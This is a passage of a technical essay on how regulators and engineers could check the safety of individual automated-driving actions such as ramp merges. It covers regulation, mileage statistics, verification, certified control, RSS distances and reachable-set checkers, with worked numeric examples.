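An automated car does not need federal approval before it goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of the standards includes a test of how well software drives. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) explains, a company may install an automated driving system in a vehicle that meets all the standards. A vehicle that does not meet them, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption.

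NHTSA also encourages companies to publish a safety self-assessment that covers 12 topics. The assessment is voluntary, and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, calls it that in its *Driverless Safety Report* (2025). NHTSA does not require companies to prove that their cars can merge.

Federal regulators mostly act after crashes happen. The 2021 order requires companies to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate a pattern and press for a recall. The order brought Avride's lane changes to light, but only after cars had hit things. NHTSA cautions in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified, and that companies' access to crash data affects what they report. A company that receives constant data from its own robotaxis will probably hear about more small collisions than a carmaker whose customers own the cars.

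Federal rules are changing, but not toward checking each action. The White House office that reviews regulations received a proposed rule from NHTSA on the day the agency opened the Avride investigation. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, describes the proposal as part of an effort to modernize vehicle standards and exemptions for automated vehicles.

States can be stricter. California requires a permit, and the freeway ban shows that it can restrict a permit quickly. New reporting rules from the California DMV (2026) also require companies to report certain system failures and vehicles that get stuck in the road. Monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September. Some of this information could reveal problems before they cause a crash, but it only covers what cars have already done.

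### The UN and EU rules

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets the conditions for systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant supervision. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

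The lane-change rule comes closer than anything in US law to a test of individual actions. The system may start a lane change only if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind. The calculation allows that vehicle's driver a reaction time, which can be as short as 0.4 seconds. If the approaching vehicle travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and the car changing lanes at *v*<sub>e</sub>, the smallest acceptable gap is

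(*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>e</sub>) × 0.4 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>e</sub>)² / (2 × 3) + *v*<sub>e</sub> × 1.

The first term is the distance the follower closes before it brakes, the second is the distance it closes while braking, and the third is the one-second gap that must remain. In the ramp example, the follower was travelling at 28 m/s and the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, so the terms are 3.2 m, 10.7 m and 20 m, about 34 m in total. The gap was 30 m, so by this test the ego vehicle should have waited.

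The rule limits how hard the follower has to brake, on the assumption that the follower will brake. A lane change into a 34 m gap would pass, but the following driver could still cause a crash by speeding up. The regulation also lets manufacturers choose how the car complies. They could build a separate checker that does this calculation before each lane change, or train a controller until it reliably leaves enough room and convince the approval authority with tests and documents.

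EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles. As adopted in 2022, it allowed approvals only for vehicles produced in small series. The manufacturer has to document its safety analysis, show that it manages safety properly throughout the vehicle's life, pass tests in a range of traffic situations and report on performance afterwards. The regulation's suggested target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. Like Tesla's fleet totals, this target covers driving as a whole, so meeting it wouldn't show how well a car merges.

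The UN has also drafted a regulation covering automated driving systems on all kinds of road, and its vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind any manufacturer before 2027. It centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, which authorities would examine along with the company's safety management and test results. A manufacturer might well cite a checker in that argument, but the draft doesn't require one.

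### What may a car assume about other drivers?

Any calculation that a merge is safe depends on assumptions about what the other drivers might do. Under IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, developers who use a mathematical model of safety should state what they assume about other road users, including how fast they may travel, how hard they may accelerate or brake, and how long they may take to respond. The standard specifies which of these assumptions developers have to consider in common situations, such as following a car or driving beside one.

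The standard doesn't set the values, so two companies could both follow it and still disagree about the merge on the ramp, because one assumes that the follower will never accelerate and the other allows for it. The standard is also voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts it, so a company may choose its assumptions without disclosing them.

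## Why certify each action instead of testing or verifying the whole controller?

Regulators mostly ask for evidence about the whole vehicle, such as how far it has driven and which tests it has passed. Checking each action would add little if that evidence could show that a learned controller merges safely, and would be unnecessary if a mathematical proof could. The case for checking each action therefore depends on neither testing nor proof being good enough. This is easier to defend for proof than for testing, which has achieved more than its critics expected.

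### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and it could still be lucky for a long time. The test should therefore be long enough that such a car would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

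(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, and by the same method a single death during the test raises the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars are only 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the imaginary fleet.

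Real fleets have grown much larger than that. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, but a company doesn't need that many if its cars are sufficiently safer than human drivers. A car ten times safer than a human has about a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

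Waymo's announcement doesn't include a count of deaths, so its mileage can't be used directly in the formula. The human rate also covers motorcycles and every kind of road, whereas Waymo drives mostly in cities.

Injuries are common enough that testing for them takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its 270 million miles. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently puts the reduction at 81% over about 50 million driverless miles. So road testing can show that an automated car injures fewer people than human drivers do, at least for a company that can afford the mileage.

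Establishing this for merges alone is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one merge in 10 million ends in a serious crash, a fleet needs to complete about 30 million merges without a serious crash. If its cars merge once every 10 miles, that takes 300 million miles.

### Old miles and new software

The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion but notes that the inference assumes an unchanged system and an unchanged pattern of use.

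Companies update their software often. Avride released three updates to its lane-change behaviour over 80 days, about 40 days apart. Its 200 or so cars would cover 4.8 million miles between updates if they drove around the clock at 25 mph. That is just enough to draw any conclusion about the rate of injuries, and less than 2% of the distance needed for the rate of deaths.

Waymo pools its miles across software releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking similarly combine data from several manufacturers. Pooling is sensible for judging whether Waymo's service has been safer than human driving so far, but it can hide a bad release. Through December 2025, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles. If its latest release had doubled that rate for 10 million miles, the pooled rate would have risen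 only to about 0.75. Waymo could detect the problem by analyzing that release separately, since it would have about 14 injury crashes instead of the expected 7, but only after those crashes had happened.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, go further and argue that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. That seems too strong. An update to how the car parks gives little reason to doubt the evidence about merging, and a developer with 200 million good miles deserves more trust than one with none. But retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to alter, so someone has to explain why the old miles still count as evidence.

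Waymo accepts that it can't establish the safety of a new release from its past record, and it assesses each release separately. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before deploying a safety-relevant update.

### What simulation can and can't replace

Simulation is the obvious way to test a release before it reaches the road. Waymo's automated reviewer, the Critic, checks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The simulated miles alone exceed the 11 billion needed to detect a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. A company can also run the same simulated merges on every release, so simulation is a good way to deal with updates.

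Turning the results into a crash rate is difficult. The usual approach is to divide driving into types of scenario, multiply how often each type occurs by how often the car crashes in it, and add up the products. Suppose followers speed up to close the gap in one merge out of 100, but the simulator has them do it in one out of 1,000. The estimated rate of these crashes will be ten times too low, and simulating another billion miles won't correct it. Developers can measure such frequencies on the road, but they need to know how often drivers respond this way to this particular car, and that may change with the new software.

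Scenario tests have a similar limit. If a car passes 1,000 test merges without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 0.3% of merges like those tested, but we can't apply that bound to other kinds of merges. The estimated crash rate also leaves out any type of scenario that nobody thought to test, however dangerous it is.

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests, but doubted that even these could establish safety before cars went into public use. They suggested pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo's gradual expansion has roughly followed this approach, and its results so far are a strong argument for testing, though the argument is weaker for a company with 200 cars and a new controller.

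### Proving something about the network

A proof would avoid the statistics. Verifying a neural network means proving a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output is in that set". For a planner that receives positions and speeds, engineers can write such a statement exactly. One useful example might be that the planner never steers into the next lane when a car there is less than 10 m behind and closing.

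Verifying a whole controller is harder than testing it. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero if it isn't. Each unit therefore has two modes, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Within each combination the network is a simple linear formula, so the difficulty is the number of combinations. Reluplex, a tool from 2017, could rule out large groups of them at once, and its developers used it to prove properties of experimental 300-unit networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

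Later tools can handle much larger networks. By the mid-2020s, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition several years running, could handle some networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but some driving networks have billions. Most of those results also show only that small changes to one particular input, such as slightly brighter pixels, can't change the output, which could still be wrong for all of those inputs. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that verification of networks was promising but that nobody had demonstrated it at industrial scale.

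Size may be the easier problem, because tools and computers improve. Nobody knows how to state what a perception network should do, and that problem is harder. For example, to prove that the network reports a pickup in the next lane whenever the camera image shows one, we would need a formula that defines which images show one, and no such formula exists. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they can't write such a definition.

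A proof is of little use until somebody has decided what it should prove, and that decision matters more now that proofs take less labour to write. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the labour with seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. AI systems can now write much of a proof like that, so labour is a weaker objection to verification than it was in 2021.

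Even with a perfect specification, verifying a planner takes more than proving a statement about one decision, because a merge is a long series of decisions and each one changes what the other drivers do. The proof would have to cover every sequence of events that the planner, the car's mechanics and the other drivers could produce together. It would therefore need assumptions about other drivers, just as a checker does, and the developer would have to repeat it after each round of retraining.

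### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking a driving action may be much easier than choosing one, just as checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving it. To choose a merge among three followers, Liu and colleagues' method has about 86 million combinations of movements to consider. A program can check one proposed four-second trajectory by comparing it, every tenth of a second, with the furthest that each of the three followers could have travelled by then, which takes 120 comparisons.

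Checking an action also requires a proof about only that action, in the present traffic, for the next few seconds. A proof about the whole network has to hold in every possible situation, including ones that no car will encounter.

Some answers are hard to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. The program can prove a yes by showing how the points match up, but confirming a no seems to require trying every possible match. A checker in a car avoids this problem because it never has to confirm that a merge is unsafe. It rejects any action that comes without good enough evidence of safety, so it will occasionally reject a manoeuvre that would have gone well, which is called a false veto.

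### Simplex

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one is much older than learned driving. The Simplex architecture runs a complicated controller that performs well but is hard to verify in parallel with a simple, conservative one that has been carefully verified. The complicated controller could be a neural network. Engineers define a safe region, which contains all the states in which the system is within its limits and no disaster, such as a collision, has occurred. Inside it they define a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complicated controller drives until the system reaches the edge of the recovery region, and then the simple one takes over.

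On a ramp, the plain controller might only brake, at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop, so at that speed the recovery region includes any position with at least 50 m of ramp left. If the end of the ramp were the only hazard, the learned controller could take any action that kept the car in this region. Boeing used a similar arrangement in the 777, which runs a sophisticated flight controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

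Jackson and colleagues object that Simplex guards against a bad controller, when in a car the perception software is more complicated and makes more mistakes. If that software misses a pickup truck, both controllers act as though the lane were empty. The perception software therefore remains in the trusted base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the safety guarantee to hold.

### Can a checker look for itself?

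An engineer could instead give the checker its own simple perception software. Jackson and colleagues considered this but abandoned it because they wanted a checker with three properties that seemed to conflict: verifiable (small enough for a proof), tolerant (intervening only when necessary), and sensitive (preventing avoidable collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions).

Falling snow shows the conflict, because some of a lidar's laser reflections come from snowflakes. A simple checker that brakes whenever a few reflections come from nearby will brake for snow on an empty road. One that ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10% of the total will miss a motorcycle that produces fewer than that. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it is complicated, and for cameras it would probably have to be another neural network.

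This argument rests on examples, not a theorem, and a checker that lacks one of the properties can still be useful. Automatic emergency braking often acts too late to avoid a crash entirely, yet carmakers install it because it helps. Waymo seems to have given up verifiability, since its validation layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer may well be tolerant and sensitive, but nobody could verify it in the way Jackson and colleagues have in mind, so the evidence for it has to come from testing.

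### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, requires the main controller to do the difficult work and justify its actions. The controller sends the checker a certificate containing the action it proposes, the sensor readings that support the action, and, where necessary, a note on how to interpret the readings. For example, the certificate might propose continuing at the present speed, include a few hundred lidar points, and give the distance within which those points show the lane to be clear. If the certificate fails, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to MIT CSAIL's project page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

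The sensor signs each reading with a cryptographic code, so the controller can choose which readings to send but can't alter them or make them up. The signature would also need to cover the time of the reading, because otherwise an old scan of an empty lane would pass the check. In timing experiments, signing and checking 100 lidar points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the sensor and the checker. RSA, a standard public-key method, took about half a second, which is far too slow for a moving car.

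The trusted base then consists of the sensors, the checker, the low-level control software, the brakes and the steering. The perception software and the learned controller are outside it. If either fails, the car may stop unnecessarily, but it shouldn't carry out an action that lacks evidence.

The lidar certificate shows how simple the checker can be. A laser reflection is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before that point. The controller removes the points it classifies as snow and sends the rest to the checker. The checker confirms that every remaining point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points span the lane, and that no two neighbouring points are too far apart. If the largest permitted sideways gap is 20 cm, an obstacle within the stopping distance that is 25 cm wide and tall enough to cross a row of points would block at least one of those beams.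 That beam would reflect from too close, and the checker would reject the certificate.

The controller also can't hide an obstacle by leaving out the obstacle's points, because that leaves a hole in the coverage, and the checker rejects any hole regardless of what was in it.

### The case study with the model car

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with scraps of paper for snow. When the controller filtered out the snow correctly, the checker accepted the certificate and the car could continue. When they made the controller also filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the remaining points were too far apart and the checker rejected the certificate.

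The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the researchers proved by hand that the checker met its specification. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because all but 98 of the controller's lines belonged to general-purpose libraries. But this controller used no machine learning, and a real perception system would be vastly larger.

A second type of certificate covers lane lines. The controller sends the checker a camera image and its estimated curves for the edges of the lane. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match markings in the image. On recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the checker caught several lane-detection errors, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Jackson and colleagues had not verified this checker's code.

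These are small demonstrations that the idea can work. The model car couldn't measure its speed accurately, so the checker assumed it was always at top speed. The researchers had not implemented the signatures on the car. A pole thinner than the permitted gap could go undetected, and the checker treats a paper bag the same as a rock.

More importantly for merging, the certificate covers only driving straight ahead in one lane. It shows which space is free of obstacles at one instant. The same method could show that the next lane is empty for some distance behind the car, which would be enough for a merge on a quiet road. In dense traffic, the certificate would have to establish the position and speed of the car behind in that lane, then rely on an assumption about what its driver will do, which no sensor reading can prove.

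Certified control also requires the main controller to produce a certificate for each action. Jackson and colleagues admit that a bug can prevent it from producing a good certificate for a safe action, and that this is a problem when stopping is itself risky. They also assume that a logical argument can justify the controller's decisions, but an end-to-end network that outputs only steering and braking gives no such argument. A separate program could look for the evidence, and it wouldn't need verification because the checker doesn't rely on either the program or the network being correct. But if the program often failed to find the evidence, the checker would often reject safe merges.

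### What happens to an unsafe action

A checker that only rejected unsafe actions would leave the car without an action to execute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways to ensure a safe action into masking, replacement and projection.

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a ramp at 24 m/s with 106 m left, and its only safe option so far is to brake to a stop at 4 m/s² before the ramp ends. Actions are checked once a second, and the controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next second. The car would then be moving at 26 m/s with 81 m of ramp left but would need 84.5 m to stop, so the action is unsafe.

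- **Masking** removes unsafe options before the controller chooses. Here it would allow only accelerations up to about 1.5 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.
- **Replacement** discards the unsafe action and substitutes a safe one, either at random from the safe options or from a prepared fallback manoeuvre. Here the fallback is to brake.
- **Projection** finds the safe action closest to the one the controller wanted. Here it would reduce the acceleration from 2 to about 1.5 m/s².

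Replacement and projection are both safety filters, which check actions and supply a safe one when they reject the controller's choice. Projection has the advantage of interfering least on the ramp, but it needs a measure of how close two actions are, which may not exist for a choice such as "go ahead of the truck or behind it". Masking needs the full set of safe actions before the controller chooses, which can take too long to calculate in traffic. Replacement with a fallback needs only one check and one prepared manoeuvre. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible choice in complicated situations with little time.

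The comparison used two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five reinforcement-learning algorithms. Training also went better when the controller received a small penalty each time the safety check intervened. Neither problem involves other agents that react, so the ranking may not hold for a merge.

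In all three cases, the check never labels an unsafe action safe, provided that its model covers everything the car and the other vehicles might do. It may still mistake a safe action for an unsafe one.

### Why checking one step at a time is enough

An action can be harmless for the next second and still leave the car in a position where every option ends in a crash. The one-second plans in the 2016 double merge had this weakness. The solution is to check both the action and what the car could do afterwards.

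The car begins with a verified fallback, a manoeuvre that is safe from the present moment until the car reaches a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still at the side of the road. "Safe" means safe against everything that the stated assumptions allow other drivers to do. At each step the controller proposes an action, and the checker accepts it only if two conditions hold:

1. The action is safe while it lasts.
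2. Wherever it may leave the car, another verified fallback is available from there.

If both hold, the car carries out the action and stores the new fallback. Otherwise, it carries out the next part of the old fallback, which is still verified because the original check covered all of it.

The proof is by induction. The car starts with a verified fallback. If it has one at any step, it has one at the next, whether or not the checker accepts the proposed action. It therefore always has one and never carries out an unverified action. Krasowski and colleagues prove a version of this result, and control engineers call the property recursive feasibility.

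The earlier seconds on the ramp show how this works. The car starts at 20 m/s with 150 m of ramp, and its first fallback is to brake to a stop at 4 m/s², which takes 50 m. Each second, the controller outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Proposed second | Speed afterwards | Ramp left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 22 m/s | 129 m | 60.5 m | accept |
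| second | 24 m/s | 106 m | 72 m | accept |
| third | 26 m/s | 81 m | 84.5 m | reject |

After the rejection, the car still has the fallback from the second step, so it brakes from 24 m/s and stops with 34 m to spare. It doesn't have to search for an escape in an emergency because it already has one. It uses the same fallback if the controller crashes or takes too long to respond. The 34 m margin is partly due to the infrequent checks; with a check every tenth of a second, the car could have accelerated for about another 0.9 seconds.

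The proof doesn't depend on how good the controller is. A controller that chose its actions at random would have the same safety guarantee, though it would rarely reach its destination. A developer can therefore retrain the controller every week without losing the guarantee. The proof's assumptions still need testing. For example, if the checker assumes that followers never accelerate at more than 3 m/s², recordings of any traffic can help to test that. Those recordings remain valid when the controller changes, though they may go out of date if people start to drive differently around automated cars.

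The fallback has to change when the car crosses the lane line. While the car is on the ramp, it can always brake to a stop before the end. Once it is partly in the next lane, braking hard could put it in the path of the car behind in that lane, and it may no longer be able to steer back. The checker can let it cross only if a new fallback is ready, such as continuing in the new lane with enough room for the car behind to slow down.

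## How is the safety of a merge calculated?

A checker needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can test many times a second. The definition can require a minimum distance between cars, keep the ego vehicle out of anywhere another car could reach, or limit how quickly a safety margin may shrink. Each of these gives a definite answer about whether a merge is safe, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the driver behind.

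### The minimum distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, because a car with vehicles on every side cannot stop one of them from driving into it. They therefore require only that the car never cause a crash and that it be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

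The best-known rule covers one car following another. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it ever would. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes. To stop in time, it must have been at least this far back:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
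- ρ is the longest time the rear car takes to respond.
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- *b*<sub>min</sub> is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *b*<sub>max</sub> is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the total is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

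The formula only compares where the two cars end up, so it needs a proof that they can't touch on the way. Hasuo (2022) gives a short one in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. In the worst case, once the rear car starts to gain on the front car, it keeps gaining until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula covers both moments. The proof works only if *b*<sub>min</sub> is smaller than *b*<sub>max</sub>, because otherwise the gap could be smallest between those moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the same rule and a way to turn the proved model into Python code without losing the guarantee.

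In the ramp example, the ego vehicle is the front car. After four seconds it is moving at 28 m/s, and with *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s² its stopping distance is 49 m. The table gives the gap that each of the three followers needs, first for an alert driver who brakes hard (ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 6 m/s²) and then for one who reacts more slowly and brakes more gently (ρ = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s²).

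| The follower | Actual gap | Gap needed, alert driver | Gap needed, slower driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| has slowed to 24 m/s | 22 m | 13.1 m | 60.5 m |
| has held 28 m/s | 14 m | 32.8 m | 92.5 m |
| has sped up to 32 m/s | 6 m | 55.1 m | 128.5 m |

For the alert driver who holds 28 m/s, the first three terms are 14, 0.1 and 67.7 m, and subtracting the fourth, 49 m, gives 32.8 m. With the alert driver's values, a checker would accept the gap behind the ego vehicle only if the follower had slowed. With the slower driver's values, it would refuse all three merges, including the one that went smoothly.

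The formula is exact, but whether a merge passes depends on parameter values that somebody has to choose. Hasuo quotes an example set with a response time of 0.3 seconds, *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *a* = 2 m/s². The short response time reduces the required gap, but the follower that slowed would still need 33.9 m with these values, and the checker would refuse that merge too. Braking matters most at these speeds. For the follower at 28 m/s, lowering *b*<sub>min</sub> from 6 to 4 m/s² accounts for more than half of the difference between 32.8 m and 92.5 m.

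The values for response time and braking are also much easier to justify when the ego vehicle is the one following, because they depend on its own computer and brakes, and engineers can measure them. In a merge, they depend on another vehicle and its driver, who may be looking at a phone.

### What a car owes when it cuts in

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Under RSS, this determines which car has to act. If the cars are already in the same lane and the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake. If they are in neighbouring lanes without enough lengthwise distance, whichever car is moving sideways toward the other must stop that movement. A merging car therefore needs the minimum lengthwise distance behind it before it gets too close sideways. Once it has entered the lane with enough room, the follower is responsible for keeping the distance.

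RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes both cars might accelerate toward each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. If the ego vehicle is moving across at 1.2 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the cars can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² and brake sideways at 0.8 m/s², the safe sideways distance is about 1.7 m. Cars centred in 3.5 m lanes are about 1.6 m apart, so the lengthwise gap has to be adequate almost from the start of the lane change.

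This changes the result for the follower that slows down. The 22 m gap at the end is long enough for an alert driver, but two seconds into the manoeuvre the gap is 20 m and the rule requires 35.6 m. The gap doesn't become adequate until about 3.4 seconds. To comply, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate in its own lane for that long, using up about 80 m of ramp, before moving across. The follower would also have to slow down in response to the indicator alone, which only some drivers do.

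RSS is stricter than the UN lane-change test. At the start of this merge, RSS requires 56.8 m with the alert driver's values, while the UN test required 34 m. The UN test assumes that the merging car keeps its speed, whereas RSS accounts for the possibility that it brakes hard as soon as it has moved over.

Where two routes join, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add rules for right of way. A car without priority may still enter as long as the car with priority can stop in time. They consider this crucial in dense traffic, where a car that had to wait until its entry affected no other driver might never merge.

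RSS also covers drivers who break the rules. If the follower fails to respond properly and a collision is coming, the ego vehicle must avoid it if it can do so without causing another. It plans its escape by assuming that the follower will continue as it is. In the ramp example, the ego vehicle might accelerate away or move back onto the ramp, if either is still possible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would happen on a multi-lane road if every driver followed these rules. For a merge, the important assumption is that the driver behind responds within ρ and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. A driver who speeds up for four seconds to close the gap violates this assumption. Raising *a* doesn't help, because the formula allows for acceleration only during the response time.

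### Everywhere the other cars could go

A reachable set contains every position that another vehicle could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on its behaviour. If the ego vehicle stays out of all these sets, it won't collide with the other vehicles during that time, however they move within those limits.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) use such sets to verify what they call legal safety, which means that the automated vehicle must not cause an accident whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their program checks each intended trajectory from an existing planner and supplies a fallback in critical situations.

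*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes how to calculate the sets. A car's tyres limit how hard it can accelerate, brake or turn. If the limit is *a*<sub>max</sub> in any direction, after *t* seconds the car is somewhere in a circle of radius ½*a*<sub>max</sub>*t*², centred on the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The program then keeps only the part of the circle that the car could reach by following its lane, without reversing or exceeding a realistic maximum speed, such as 110% of the speed limit.

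For the follower on the highway, *a*<sub>max</sub> is 10 m/s² and the speed limit is 100 km/h. After four seconds the circle has its centre at 112 m and a radius of 80 m, so the follower's front bumper could be anywhere from 32 to 192 m ahead of where it started. If its speed can't exceed 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), the bumper can be at most 122 m ahead. The ego vehicle's rear bumper is at 126 m by then, so the two can't have touched.

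Orzechowski and colleagues calculate the set for short intervals of time, not only for single moments, so the checker can't miss a collision that would happen between two checks. They also use shapes slightly larger than necessary, which are quick to calculate and can only make the checker more cautious.

Avoiding contact for four seconds is not enough, though. By then the ego vehicle is travelling at 28 m/s and the follower could be travelling at 30.6 m/s, so the front edge of the set would catch up about 1.6 seconds later. The ego vehicle could stay ahead of it only by speeding too. Nobody could drive in a lane at the legal speed if they had to allow for every car behind them to continue at 110% of the limit without slowing down.

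The method therefore has to rely on the follower's duty to keep its distance. Orzechowski and colleagues leave out hidden traffic approaching from behind in the ego vehicle's own lane because they consider a rear-end collision the rear driver's fault unless the ego vehicle cut in too closely. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that RSS and reachable sets both exclude behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible.

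A reachable-set check still requires choosing values for how fast the follower responds and how hard it brakes, because these determine the safe distance used to decide whether the ego vehicle cut in too closely. The advantage of reachable sets is that they handle curved roads, crossing traffic and a car moving into the same gap from the far lane without a separate rule for each situation.

### Checking a lane change that a learned policy proposes

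Suppose a learned policy decides to merge, and the system makes a new decision every half second. The check then has four steps.

1. The checker takes the next half second of the policy's plan.
2. It calculates the reachable sets of all nearby vehicles, from now until the ego vehicle would be in a safe state.
3. A conventional planner looks for a fallback trajectory that begins where the half second ends. At first this might be to straighten up and brake on the ramp, which takes 55 m from 21 m/s at 4 m/s².
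4. The checker accepts the action if neither the half second nor the fallback overlaps any of the sets. Otherwise the car carries out the fallback that it verified at the previous step, as in the induction argument for checking one step at a time.

The rest of the policy's plan doesn't have to be safe against everything other road users might do. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), for example, a verifier checks the planned trajectory against the vehicle's physical limits and the traffic rules, but it checks only the fallback against the worst that other road users might do. The policy can therefore assume in its plan that the follower will yield. It may signal, accelerate and perhaps edge toward the line while it can still move back. If the follower slows down, the next set of reachable positions starts from a lower speed, and a fallback in the new lane may become available. If the follower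 doesn't slow down, the ego vehicle can still stay on the ramp.

This makes the method less conservative than its worst-case sets would lead one to expect. But once the ego vehicle can no longer return to the ramp, its fallback has to be in the new lane, which requires a safe distance to the car behind.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to decisions from a large language model, such as whether to change lanes. It calculates which positions and speeds the ego vehicle itself could reach while carrying out the decision, obeying the traffic rules and avoiding every place that other vehicles might occupy. If none remain at some future moment, the vehicle can't carry out the decision safely. This suits a model that outputs a phrase like "change left" rather than a trajectory, because the check covers every way of doing what the phrase describes.

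### Cars out of sight

A checker can also allow for vehicles that the sensors can't see. Orzechowski and colleagues find each edge of the visible area from which a vehicle with right of way could appear, and place an imaginary vehicle there. They don't know its position, speed or direction, so they give each a range and calculate a set that covers all the combinations.

The simulated sensor has a range of 50 m. While the ego vehicle is on the ramp, a car just beyond that range could be travelling at 30.6 m/s. By the time the ego vehicle had accelerated to 28 m/s, that car could be 24 m behind it and still closing. The checker has to assume that such a car is there until the sensors show otherwise. A longer sensor range would improve this kind of merge more than a better policy would, because a policy can't prove that the road beyond the sensor's range is empty.

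### Learning how the follower drives

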